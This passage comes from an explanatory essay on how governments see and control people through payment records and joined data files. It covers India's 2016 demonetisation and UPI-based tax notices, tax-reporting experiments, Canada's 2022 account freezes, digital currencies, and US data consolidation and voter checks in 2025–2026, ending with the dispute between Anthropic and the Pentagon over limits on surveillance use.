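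Dissent may be especially hard for a model to recognise under a harsh government. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Yang's argument that repression stops the behaviour from which a model could learn the early signs of unrest. They add that Chinese models are trained to avoid direct answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Officials who relied on such models might find it harder to see what people were angry about.

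## India: cash, digital payments and the informal economy

A language model can read only what somebody has written, and a shopper who buys tomatoes with cash writes nothing. No bank or tax office learns of the sale, and nobody at the market stall copies down the banknote's serial number. Cash is also easy to hide, like the root crops that upland farmers left in the ground.

To move 200 rupees digitally from a customer to a trader, their banks have to record both accounts, the amount and the time, and a payment app may also log the phone and its location. Banks must check their customers' identities, so each record links two named people. Someone who could search ten years of these records would know where a person shopped, who his landlord was and which party he gave money to.

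India cancelled most of its cash in one evening in 2016 and has since built the world's busiest instant payment system. In 2025 one Indian state used data from that system to send tax notices to small traders.

### Counting what nobody records

The informal economy is lawful work and trade that is not registered with, or fully reported to, the authorities, such as that of a tailor who works from home or a labourer paid in cash. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimates that about two billion people, close to 60 per cent of the world's workers, are in informal employment. The *India Employment Report 2024*, which the ILO published with the Institute for Human Development in Delhi, puts the share in India at nearly 90 per cent. Informal work accounts for a much smaller share of India's output, somewhat under half in the national accounts, because informal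 workers tend to produce less than formal ones.

Statisticians mostly get such figures from surveys. Some staff visit a sample of households and ask workers whether they have a contract, paid leave or social insurance. Others list the workshops and stalls in a sample of streets and ask what they earn. Statisticians then multiply the number of workers by the average output per worker to estimate the total for the country. India's survey for 2023–24 found about 73 million unincorporated businesses outside farming, with more than 120 million workers. A government can therefore estimate how many unregistered tailors there are without being able to identify them individually.

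Economists who want to measure income that people deliberately conceal often start from cash instead. They estimate how much cash the recorded economy would need and assume that people use the rest for hidden trade:

hidden income = (cash in circulation − cash that recorded trade needs) × income that each unit of cash supports in a year.

Suppose a country has 100 billion in notes, its recorded trade needs 80 billion, and each unit of cash supports ten units of income a year. The extra 20 billion in notes would then imply 200 billion of hidden income. But if people keep half of the extra notes at home as savings, the true figure is only 100 billion. In a 2018 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Medina and Schneider used a more elaborate model that infers hidden activity from its likely causes and symptoms. They estimated that hidden activity averaged about 32 per cent of GDP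 across 158 countries between 1991 and 2015. Such models depend heavily on their assumptions, and surveys are usually a better guide to how many people work informally.

Estimates of the informal economy can also change because its definition changes. In 2021, economists at the State Bank of India estimated that India's informal economy had shrunk to between 15 and 20 per cent of output, from about 52 per cent three years earlier. They counted the spread of digital payments and the number of labourers registered on a government website among the signs of formalisation. Registration made a labourer more legible to the state, but it did not necessarily mean that he had a contract or paid any tax.

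### The night India cancelled its banknotes

At 8.15 pm on 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced on television that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, then worth about US$7.50 and $15, would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up 86 per cent of the currency by value. Most people had until the end of December to deposit them at a bank, and customers who had not met the identity rules could deposit only 50,000 rupees. Modi said he was targeting corruption, counterfeit notes and "black money", meaning wealth hidden from the tax authorities. Anyone holding a large amount of undeclared cash in these notes would have to explain it to a bank or lose it.

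People returned almost all of the cancelled ₹500 and ₹1,000 notes. The Reserve Bank of India's *Currency Management*, the chapter on banknotes in its annual report for 2017–18, puts the value of the returned notes at ₹15.31 trillion. NDTV's *99.3% Of Rs Old Rs 500, Rs 1,000 Notes Returned To Banks* compares this with the ₹15.41 trillion in circulation before the announcement. Either people held little black money in cash, or those who did found others to deposit it for them. The total doesn't show which, but the deposits were recorded under names, and the income tax department soon identified about 1.8 million people whose deposits did not seem to fit their tax records.

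To keep the plan secret, the government had printed few replacement notes beforehand, so usable currency fell by 75 per cent overnight. New notes then reached some districts much sooner than others, for reasons that had little to do with how their economies were performing. *Cash and the Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) compared these districts to measure the damage, using a household employment survey and satellite images of lights at night, both of which also reflect informal activity.

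Output fell about four percentage points more in the worst-hit districts than in the least affected ones. Adding up the effects across the country, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that the shortage reduced economic activity by at least 3 per cent in November and December, and growth for the quarter by at least two percentage points. The losses faded over the next few months as new notes arrived.

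Output fell far less than the supply of cash because people found other ways to pay. In districts with fewer notes, they used cards and e-wallets more. Some shopkeepers may also have given credit or accepted the old notes. Shopkeepers can do this safely only if they know their customers, so local knowledge would have partly made up for the shortage of cash that the central government had created.

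Cash hides individual payments from the government, but its value still depends on a decision made in the capital. Modi could invalidate most of the country's cash without knowing who held it, but he could not cancel one opponent's notes while leaving other people's valid.

### A record of small purchases

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) began operating a few months before the government withdrew the notes. A customer scans a printed code with a phone, and the money moves from one bank account to another within seconds. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the system and connects the banks and the apps. Traders don't need a card machine, and for most of UPI's history they have paid no fee.

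People made 24.72 billion UPI payments in November 2026, or about 824 million a day, according to Prokerala's *Festive cheer* (2026). That is more than one a day for every two people in India. Prokerala's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026) reports from central bank data that UPI accounted for 86.7 per cent of the country's recorded payments in the first half of the year, but only 9.6 per cent of their value. Companies and banks make large transfers through other systems, which kept records long before UPI existed, so UPI mainly adds small purchases to the record. The average UPI payment fell from ₹1,848 in 2021 to ₹1,297 (about US$14) in 2026.

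The records are only somewhat dispersed. Each bank holds its own customers' entries, and NPCI routes payments between banks. In 2025 two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handled roughly four-fifths of UPI payments. A tax inspector, who once needed local knowledge of every bazaar, could learn a great deal from the records of a few companies.

### Tax notices for street vendors

In July 2025 tax officials in Karnataka, the southern state whose capital is Bengaluru, sent notices to about 13,000 small businesses. They had spent six months matching payments received through the main payment apps against the register for India's goods and services tax (GST), according to A2Z Taxcorp's *Karnataka GST dept uses UPI data to catch 13,000 evaders*. Other counts of the notices range from just over 10,000 to about 14,000. The state's deputy chief minister gave the higher figure in Taxo.online's *GST notice*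 (2025).

This was third-party reporting, in which an employer, bank, payment firm or other third party sends the tax authority information about a taxpayer. A business must register for GST once its yearly sales pass ₹2 million for services or ₹4 million for goods, according to Takshashila's *No UPI, Only Cash* (2025). The threshold for goods, then worth about US$47,000, is based on sales, not profit, so a shop that reached it with a 5 per cent margin would earn its owner ₹200,000 a year. Some traders said officials wanted between ₹4 million and ₹5 million in arrears going back to 2021, according to Taxo.online's *Using UPI data, government cracks down on un-registered traders* (2025).

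The payment data could overstate or understate a trader's taxable sales. Traders told the chief minister that the totals included loans and personal transfers, as The Week's *GST notice row Won't pursue cases 2-3 years old assures CM* (2025) reports. Some also sold goods on which no GST was due. The officials replied that the totals probably understated sales, because they left out cash and cards. Both objections can be true of the same shop. Officials could use the payment records to decide whom to question, but they still needed the trader to explain what the money was for. In The Week's *GST notices based on UPI transaction Traders on warpath* (2025), a tax official stressed that the notices were not final demands and that the department would drop them if the trader's reply was convincing.

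Traders' associations called for a boycott of UPI and a strike on 25 July, and vendors in Bengaluru began asking for cash. Free Press Journal's *Bengaluru Street Vendors Shun UPI After GST Notices* describes customers struggling to return to notes after using UPI even to buy a single cigarette. Returning to cash also didn't protect traders from scrutiny of earlier transactions, because officials already had data covering the financial years from 2021–22 to 2024–25, according to Business Today's *Karnataka GST crackdown explained* (2025).

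On 23 July, after meeting the associations, the chief minister, Siddaramaiah, said the state would not pursue cases two to three years old, and the traders called off the strike. Unlike the villagers Scott describes, the traders had no local headman to undercount them. They relied on their numbers and their votes, which would be much less useful against a ruler who did not need to win elections.

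The state remained interested in the data. D. K. Shivakumar, the deputy chief minister during the dispute, had said he would ask the national government to withdraw the notices. By June 2026 he was chief minister, and the news agency IANS (2026) reported in *Karnataka CM* that he had ordered tax officials to use data analytics and "360-degree monitoring" to prevent evasion. Their department was also working on fraud detection with an engineering institute in Hyderabad.

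Press reports show that some vendors returned to cash, but nobody seems to have measured how many or for how long. Nationally, UPI kept growing by more than 20% a year.

A fee may threaten that growth more than the tax notices did. In September 2026 NPCI announced that from 15 October merchants would pay 0.4 per cent, up to ₹300, on most UPI payments above ₹2,000. Opposition parties called it a tax. Petrol station owners said they would refuse larger UPI payments if they had to bear the cost. Murthy (2026), in the newspaper Kannada Prabha, reported that shops in Ghaziabad, near Delhi, had put up signs refusing UPI altogether. On 13 October NPCI postponed the fee until after Diwali, according to The Hitavada's *MDR on UPI transactions deferred* (2026). After Diwali, on 19 November, Madhyamam's *UPI MDR rates may be delayed again* (2026) reported that the government and the central bank had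 still not agreed on a date.

*Small merchants may rethink accepting UPI over cash* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes a retailers' association, which warned that sales moved off UPI would no longer feed into GST reporting. Ramakrishnan's *UPI MDR Debate* (2026) cites another association's fear that traders would split bills or take payment into personal accounts. A trader who split a ₹6,000 bill into three payments of ₹2,000 would save ₹24, and officials would still see the full amount. Money paid into the trader's personal account, however, would look like a gift from a friend.

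### What third-party reporting does to evasion

The best evidence that such information changes behaviour comes from tax experiments elsewhere. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), by Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, describes an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 people. Officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and left the other half unaudited. The audits found that people had concealed roughly 40 per cent of the income that no one else reported, but only about 0.3 per cent of the income that an employer, bank or other third party also reported.

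Nearly all Danish income is subject to third-party reporting, which leaves few chances to cheat and helps explain Danes' high tax payments. Their well-known trust in government cannot explain why they were so much more honest about one kind of income than another. The true gap in honesty may be even wider, because auditors can easily miss cash earnings that left no trace.

The next year, the researchers sent some people letters threatening an audit. The threats made people report more of the income that only they knew about but had almost no effect on income that third parties reported.

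Firms can also create a paper trail for one another. Under a value added tax, a baker can deduct the tax he paid on flour, but only if he has an invoice from the miller. The miller would like to hide the sale and the baker wants it on record, so each makes it harder for the other to cheat. The person who buys the bread has nothing to deduct and so no reason to ask for a receipt. Dina Pomeranz tested this in Chile in *No Taxation without Information* (2015). The tax authority sent letters to about 100,000 firms, chosen at random from more than 400,000, warning that it was watching them more closely. Firms that received the warning paid more tax, mostly on sales to consumers. The letters had much less effect on sales between firms, where an invoice already existed.

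In a second experiment, Pomeranz had the tax authority warn a random half of some 5,600 small firms it suspected of evasion that they would be audited. Their suppliers then paid more tax too, although the authority had not written to them. Threatening one firm with an audit can thus help officials learn about several others, provided the firms give each other invoices.

The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to extend the trail to the final customer. Shoppers who asked for a receipt with their taxpayer number got back a share of the tax and a chance to win a monthly lottery. They could check online whether the shop had reported the sale, and complain if it had not. In *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019), Joana Naritomi compared retailers with wholesalers, which had few final customers, and found that the programme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21 per cent over four years. Tax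 revenue net of the rewards rose by 9.3 per cent. The programme also gave the state a record of what millions of named people had bought and where, which it did not need in order to tax the shops.

A tax authority that learns more about firms' sales does not always collect more tax. When Ecuador's tax authority told firms that other records showed higher sales than they had declared, the firms raised their declared sales but also claimed higher costs, which were harder to check. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017) that these costs offset 96 cents of every extra dollar of sales. Officials in Karnataka would face the same problem if they tried to tax a tea seller's profit using only records of the payments he received.

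These studies are the capture argument's strongest evidence on taxation. Degrave found that a land survey did not increase land tax revenue while landowners controlled its use, but employers and banks usually gain little by protecting the people they report on. A new ruler could keep their reports coming with a court order or a threat to a few hundred large companies. However, all four governments had working tax offices whose staff followed up the information, and a captor might not have such offices.

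### Seeing a payment and stopping it

A government that can see payments can tax people, trace them or use their spending as evidence. If it can also stop payments, it can punish people without sending anyone to their homes. The two powers often go together, but not always. Anyone can see every payment on Bitcoin's public ledger, but no government can cancel one. In 2016 India's government stopped people from spending most of their notes, even though it couldn't see who had them.

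Canada used both powers in February 2022. Truck drivers and others protesting against Covid-19 rules had blocked streets in Ottawa for more than two weeks when the government invoked the Emergencies Act. An order under the act required banks to stop serving anyone taking part in the banned protests. The banks needed no court order, and the people affected could not sue them for complying in good faith. The federal police gave banks some names, but banks also had to check whether their customers were involved. The banks froze about 280 accounts and other financial products holding roughly C$8 million. Some accounts were joint, so spouses who had not protested also lost access to their money. Most of the freezes lasted less than a week, and the government ended the emergency on 23 February.

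A public inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold for declaring the emergency. In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court disagreed. He ruled that invoking the act had been unreasonable and that the financial measures had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, partly because they set no objective standard for deciding whose accounts to freeze. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his decision in January 2026, almost four years after the protesters got their money back. The freezes had served their purpose before any judge considered them, though the courts could still set a precedent for the next government.

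Two months before the 2024 general election, India's main opposition party, Congress, announced that the income tax department had frozen its accounts in a dispute over its 2018–19 return. A tribunal soon let the party use the accounts again, as long as it left the disputed sum in them. The department presented the matter as ordinary debt collection, while Congress called it an attack on democracy. Because the same order can serve either purpose, someone who had captured the state could use it against opponents and present it as debt collection.

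Several central banks now issue or plan their own digital money, known as central bank digital currency. China has piloted its version, the e-CNY, since 2020. Commercial banks provide the electronic wallets, and the central bank promises "managed anonymity", with privacy for small payments and traceability for large ones. A user can open the most limited wallet with only a phone number. But Chinese phone companies register numbers to identity cards, so the police could probably still identify the user, even if a shopkeeper could not. Since January 2026, balances in bank wallets have earned interest, which makes them more like ordinary deposits.

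The European Commission proposed a law for a digital euro in 2023. Banks would provide the accounts, and the European Central Bank would see coded entries that it could not by itself connect to a named person. For offline payments, two people would hold their phones or cards together, and a secure chip in the payer's device would reduce its balance while the payee's balance rose by the same amount. Only the payer and the payee would know the details, though a bank would see how much its customer had loaded onto the device. The law would also forbid money that can be spent only on certain goods or until a certain date.

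| Means of payment | Who sees an individual payment | Who can block whom |
|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | Payer and payee | Nobody can block one person's payment remotely; the state can cancel notes for everyone |
| Bank account or UPI | The banks, the app and the payment network | A bank can block its customer, on its own decision or on official orders |
| e-CNY online | The bank that runs the wallet, and the central bank | The bank or the authorities can block a wallet |
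| e-CNY offline | Payer and payee at first; the operator once a device reconnects | Nobody during the payment; the operator can later stop the wallet from reloading |
| Digital euro online (proposed) | The users' banks; the central bank sees coded data | A bank can block its customer on legal grounds such as fraud or sanctions |
| Digital euro offline (proposed) | Payer and payee | Nobody during the payment; a bank can refuse to load the device |

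A digital euro would therefore give the central bank less power over individuals than the e-CNY gives China's central bank. But much of that difference comes from laws and software, and whoever captured the institutions could change both. The offline chips would be harder to change because people would already have them. They would keep working until people needed to reload them or the authorities persuaded people to install an update. Banknotes can't be updated, which would remain their main advantage over the offline chips.

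### Laws to keep cash

Some governments have recently moved to protect cash. Hungary added a right to pay in cash to its constitution in April 2025. In March 2026 nearly three-quarters of Swiss voters approved a constitutional article that obliges the central bank to guarantee the supply of cash. The article does not oblige shops to accept cash, so the number of places where Swiss residents can spend it could still fall.

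In the United States, President Trump signed an order in January 2025 forbidding federal agencies to establish, issue or promote a central bank digital currency. That July the House of Representatives voted 219 to 210 for a bill to put a ban into law. Supporters argued that such a currency would let the government watch and control what people bought. The day after the vote, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, privately issued digital tokens that keep a fixed value against the dollar. The act requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. The United States has therefore rejected one way for officials to block payments but written another into law, though officials have to go through a company to use it. Banning a digital dollar also would not affect the files the government already has, such as the tax records that immigration officials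 sought in 2025 to help find people to deport.

Swedes use cash for only about one in ten shop purchases, so a power cut or cyberattack could leave most people unable to buy food. Sweden's central bank therefore recommends that each adult keep about 1,000 kronor (roughly US$100) in cash at home, enough for a week's necessities. Norway's civil protection authority also advises people to keep some cash. Both authorities have sabotage and war in mind, but the cash would also let people trade for a while if a captor shut down their accounts. It would not finance a resistance movement, but it might give people time to find friends who could help.

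### Whether unseen exchange is shrinking

Cash use is clearly declining when measured by the number of purchases. European Central Bank surveys show that people in the euro area used cash for 72 per cent of purchases in shops and restaurants in 2019 and 52 per cent in 2024. Federal Reserve surveys show that Americans used it for 31 per cent of all their payments in 2016 and 14 per cent in 2024.

Yet the amount of cash in India has grown even as people use it for a smaller share of payments. It reached ₹42.86 trillion at the end of August 2026, up 12.5 per cent in a year, according to Business Standard's *In the age of UPI, cash still going strong* (2026). That is well over twice the value of the notes in circulation in March 2018. Much of the increase reflects a larger economy and higher prices. As a share of GDP, cash fell from a peak of 14.4 per cent in the financial year 2020–21, during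 the pandemic, then rose slightly to 12.1 per cent in 2025–26. Shirish Chandra Murmu, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, said in an August speech that currency was growing at double-digit rates despite cash's declining share of transactions, according to Prokerala's *India's cash in circulation on rise even amid surge in digital payments* (2026).

People can evidently hold more notes while spending them less often. A family may pay for vegetables by phone and keep its savings at home in cash. Officials would then see more of its daily spending but know less about its wealth. This also makes the currency-based estimates of the hidden economy less reliable, since they would count those savings as cash used in trade.

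Governments can see more cryptocurrency trading than its reputation suggests. Bitcoin's ledger shows every payment between numbered addresses, though not the owners' names. Most people buy their coins through an exchange that has checked their identity, and an investigator who connects one address to a name can often follow the money from there. Since 2022 India has required buyers to withhold 1 per cent tax on most sales, usually through the exchange. In January 2026 exchanges in dozens of countries began collecting customer data under an international framework, and their tax authorities are due to start sharing it in 2027.

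Chainalysis, a company that sells software for tracing cryptocurrency payments, estimates that addresses linked to crime and sanctions evasion received at least US$154 billion in 2025, most of it in stablecoins. It could produce this estimate only because the ledgers are public. But some currencies, such as Monero, conceal the parties and the amounts, and people can trade any coin privately for cash. These methods take more skill than paying with a banknote, and few small traders accept them.

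Informal work has declined much more slowly than cash purchases. Its share of global employment has fallen by only a few percentage points since the early 2000s, according to the ILO. An informal vendor in Bengaluru with no licence, contract or tax number can take hundreds of recorded payments a week, and officials can use those records to find him.

Murmu said cash persists especially in villages and small towns, and among older people, people on low incomes and small businesses. A new ruler who ignored these people would lose little tax revenue, but he would have fewer payment records to help him find anyone they sheltered.

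## The United States in 2025 and 2026: joining separate government files

A government can also learn more about people by joining files it already has. US government agencies have records of what most residents earn, where they were born and, for tens of millions, what medical care they receive. For decades, different agencies held these records under different laws. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 after winning an election, and his appointees began joining the files. The staff, computers and contractors were still in place, unlike in Kabul in 2021, so the new officials could use the systems immediately.

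### How separation protected people

In 1965 a committee led by the economist Richard Ruggles proposed a national data centre for federal statistics. About twenty agencies then kept these statistics on roughly 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. The committee wanted to study the economy, not individuals. But to link a household's tax and employment records, researchers needed a name or number on each record, which an official could also use to look up the household. At congressional hearings in 1966, the writer Vance Packard said he expected an American Big Brother to be a bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency. Congress never funded the centre. The computer engineer Paul Baran warned that even without it, agencies would eventually create the equivalent by connecting their own computers.

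Suppose an immigration officer is looking for a man who has moved. The tax agency may have his new address, the public health insurer his telephone number, and the Social Security Administration his place of birth. If a different law governs each file, the officer has to persuade three sets of officials, any of whom may have a legal reason to refuse. These officials then have some of the power of Scott's local intermediaries, but they lose it when they leave their jobs.

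The Privacy Act of 1974 required such refusals in many cases. An agency may not disclose a person's record without written consent unless one of twelve exceptions applies. One exception lets officials of the same agency see a record if they need it for their work. Another lets an agency share records for a "routine use" if it has described that use in a published notice and the use is compatible with its reason for collecting them. A third lets it share records with law enforcement agencies that request them in writing. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so most of the people immigration officers want to deport cannot rely on it.

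Congress passed a stricter law for tax returns in 1976, after President Nixon had tried to use them against his opponents. A 1988 law requires agencies that match benefit records by computer to check the results before cutting off anyone's benefits. All these laws restricted what officials could do with the files but left them in agencies whose heads answered to the president.

### DOGE and the order against silos

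Schwartz and Trujillo (2026) divide the recent changes into three waves in *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*. Both are lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that has sued the government over these changes. The first wave began with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Trump created on his first day back in office and that Elon Musk initially led.

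That month the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the records of federal employees, let DOGE staff into its systems. According to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026), OPM gave 20 people administrator-level permissions although they had not completed the required privacy training. The systems covered tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal workers. Judge Denise Cote ordered OPM to halt the access in June 2025, and in October 2026 she ruled that OPM had violated the Privacy Act. She wrote that modernising computers "does not necessarily require access to confidential" personal information, as quoted in Democracy Defenders Fund's *Big Win for Federal Workers* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers. OPM has since tightened its procedures.

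The government's general argument for joining files is that it makes fraud easier to find. Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14243*, told agency heads on 20 March 2025 to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records so that they could find waste, fraud and abuse. Agency heads had 30 days to rescind or change internal guidance that hindered this access. The order also called for "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held by outside companies. It applied only as far as the law allowed, so it could not override the Privacy Act.

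The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud cost the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. When Congress let the Treasury check payments against Social Security's full list of deaths, the Treasury prevented or recovered more than $31 million in wrong payments within five months. The tax experiments in Denmark and Chile also support the principle that people cheat less when officials can compare two accounts of the same transaction.

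But the Treasury could do this with a list of dead people, without the personnel files of the living. The watchdog group POGO argues that the order "isn't about efficiency", ignores good security practice and serves deportation. This motive is hard to prove, and officials may have wanted both efficiency and deportation. Whatever the motive, a link built to catch fraud can also help someone find a person, which is what matters for the capture argument.

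DOGE's access to the Social Security Administration covered far more people, since nearly every American has a record there. A judge in Maryland blocked the access in March 2025 and later issued an injunction, which the Supreme Court lifted that June while the case continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted to the court that DOGE members at the agency had shared data through an unapproved outside server. One had also signed an agreement with a political group that hoped to overturn election results in some states, though the agency had found no evidence that the group received any data. The judge has since allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence on whether DOGE defied her orders, and refused to reverse that decision, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

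### Tax, health and food aid records

The second wave of transfers sent records to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. In April 2025 the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), agreed to share data with ICE. Many immigrants without legal status pay income tax, partly because a tax record may help them if they later apply to stay. The IRS had long assured them it would keep their details confidential. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS matched about 47,000 of them to its records and handed over their addresses.

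Under the tax law, an investigator who wants a taxpayer's address from the IRS must first supply one. This stops other agencies from using tax files as a directory of where people live. In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked the IRS from sharing more data with ICE. The following February she found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, in roughly nine in ten of its disclosures, by giving ICE addresses without checking that ICE had properly supplied one first. Another judge barred ICE from using the data. The same month an appeals court refused to block the agreement in a separate case, so the courts disagreed on how much the law allowed.

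Health officials also began giving immigration authorities data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. An agreement in July 2025 gave the authorities access to records on about 79 million people. A judge blocked the use of data from 20 states in August, but in December he allowed ICE to obtain basic details from the new year, including addresses, which are usually what ICE most needs. Medical information still could not be shared.

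The Department of Agriculture asked states for data on everyone who had applied for food aid since January 2020. About 42 million people receive the aid in a typical month. More than 20 states sued, and in October 2025 a judge stopped the department from withholding money from them for refusing to share the data. Most of the other states had complied.

The documented transfers therefore covered far fewer people than the databases did. ICE did not receive 79 million medical histories or every taxpayer's address. But an immigrant cannot know whether his address was one of the 47,000, and people decide whether to see a doctor or file a tax return based on what they fear.

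### Checking voters' citizenship

The third wave joined state voter lists to federal records. Congress had created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE) in 1986 so that agencies could check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. For almost forty years, officials generally looked up immigrants one at a time by immigration number. SAVE usually had no records on people born in the United States.

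In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, of which ICE is part, connected SAVE to Social Security records and let states submit whole lists. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how a check works:

1. A state uploads voters' names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. Homeland Security sends them to the Social Security Administration, which compares them with its own records.
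3. Social Security reports whether the details match and whether each person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the state supplied only part of a number, Homeland Security receives all nine digits for its own records.
4. The state sees the results. If SAVE cannot confirm that someone is a citizen, it may tell the state to contact the voter, who may then have to produce proof.

The government told the Supreme Court that SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). That is about one voter in 2,270, so even a low error rate could account for many of the flags. If SAVE wrongly flagged one citizen in 5,000, for example, about 13,000 of the people flagged would be citizens, nearly half the total. Errors are especially likely for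 naturalised citizens, because Social Security may still list them as foreigners if they got their number before they became citizens.

On 22 June 2026 the federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the overhaul of SAVE was unlawful and blocked it. An appeals court voted two to one against suspending her ruling. The dissenting judge, Gregory Katsas, argued that SAVE only returned information about people whom the states had already identified and did not give the states Social Security numbers (Smith 2026, *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders*). This answers concerns about what states learn but not about what the centre learns, since a state's query also sends its voter list to Homeland Security. On 25 September the Supreme Court let the government use the system again while the appeal continues, with three justices dissenting.

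The Justice Department meanwhile demanded complete, unredacted voter rolls from 49 states and Washington, D.C., and at least 18 states complied, according to Rivas (2026) in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ’s nationwide voter roll crusade*. States in the programme agreed to remove, within 45 days, anyone the department flagged as ineligible. The department sued 30 states for their lists, according to News From The States.

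At a hearing in Rhode Island, Judge Mary McElroy asked a government lawyer whether ICE could use state voter lists to arrest people at home. He said no, and she asked whether he was sure. OPB's *As DOJ prepares to share state voter data with DHS* (2026) reports the exchange, and also that a key privacy officer resigned as the Justice Department prepared to share the lists. Court records later showed that the department had arranged to pass voter files to ICE's investigative arm for possible election-law cases and, in Rivas's words, "further data analysis". This arrangement does not prove that ICE used a voter list to find anyone for deportation.

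Sooknanan struck down the voter-roll policy on 9 October. According to Rivas, she found that it had removed US citizens from the rolls, and she also barred the department from using the files it already had in the national programme. The department had argued that it could treat everyone on a voter roll as the subject of a fraud investigation, so an existing notice about sharing records covered them. She called this reading "nonsensical". The department appealed and asked to keep the policy running in the meantime, describing its letters to the states as polite requests. Sooknanan (2026), in *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice*, replied on 2 November that the letters used the word "demanding" and that the department had sued every state that refused. She kept the policy blocked during the appeal.

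States may still run their own lists through SAVE. NPR also reports that the administration is compiling lists of adult citizens in every state and can again use the revived system to do so. Such lists would be less complete than the Dutch population register but would contain some of the same kinds of information.

### Buying data and searching it

Laws that limit data sharing between agencies do little to stop agencies from buying data. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past phone locations from a telephone company. But brokers sell location data from phone apps, and agencies have taken the view that they don't need a warrant to buy data that any other customer could buy. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not pass it.

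Alston and Carugati cite research from 2022 that found ICE had access to data on drivers' locations in cities where about 75 per cent of Americans live, and to utility records that could locate three in four adults. Utility records can include people who avoid the government but still want electricity. The company Flock Safety runs about 90,000 number plate readers for some 6,000 municipalities and pools their data in a network that police can search nationwide. In Oregon, plaintiffs allege that state police let federal immigration officers search state databases for years despite a state law against helping them.

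Contractors supply the software that makes such data useful. Palantir, which has long provided ICE's system for managing investigations, won a contract worth about $30 million in April 2025 for a platform called ImmigrationOS. ICE wanted it to help choose whom to deport and to track who had left. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which maps possible targets, provides a file on each and scores how likely their address is to be current. It draws partly on health department data. An officer can therefore choose a street to search as well as a person, which combines the functions of the Amsterdam dot map and the Dutch address cards.

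Palantir says its customers control their data and that it is not building a master database on Americans. Press reports in 2025 described plans to link systems across several agencies, but nobody has publicly shown that one file now holds everyone's tax, health, voting and location records. The evidence better fits a set of links between particular files, roughly as Baran predicted.

Homeland Security's public list of its AI uses includes a Palantir tool that summarises and translates tips from the public for ICE. This is a modest form of machine reading, since people chose to send the tips and an officer still decides what to do with them. ICE officers also photograph faces in the street and compare them with government pictures. In 2025 the State Department reportedly used AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for Hamas. But in a trial that July over the arrests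 of pro-Palestinian students and academics, an official testified that his team had taken most of the names it examined from Canary Mission, a website on which anonymous activists list critics of Israel. These activists therefore seem to have found more of the names than any language model did. The team reviewed more than 5,000 names and wrote between 100 and 200 reports.

A language model that searched all these sources at once could write a file on almost anyone. This is technically plausible given what such models already extract from ordinary writing, but no public evidence shows that a federal agency does it to the general population. An agency that did would not have to announce it, particularly in intelligence work.

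### When a supplier refuses

A company that supplies the AI might refuse to let officials use it in this way. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon had been using on classified networks, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that the government could already buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these scattered facts into a picture of anyone's life.

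The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal surveillance, but insisted on using the models for any lawful purpose. Because buying the data may be lawful, the two positions conflict even if both sides were sincere. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military contracts.

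Anthropic sued over two designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company sought a rehearing. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

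Anthropic's refusal looks like a weak check on surveillance. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance, but the government had shown that it could replace a supplier almost immediately. The government could also run an open-weight model without any supplier's permission. Anthropic did make the issue public and forced officials to say what they did not intend to do. This may matter in a country with courts and elections, where voters can hold officials to their word.

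The appeals ruling makes refusal riskier for the next company. If a supplier's power to limit its product counts as a security risk, a government has most reason to exclude the suppliers best able to act as a check on it. The government's worry is understandable, since few people would want a private company to decide in a crisis which orders a military system will carry out.

### Which mistakes last

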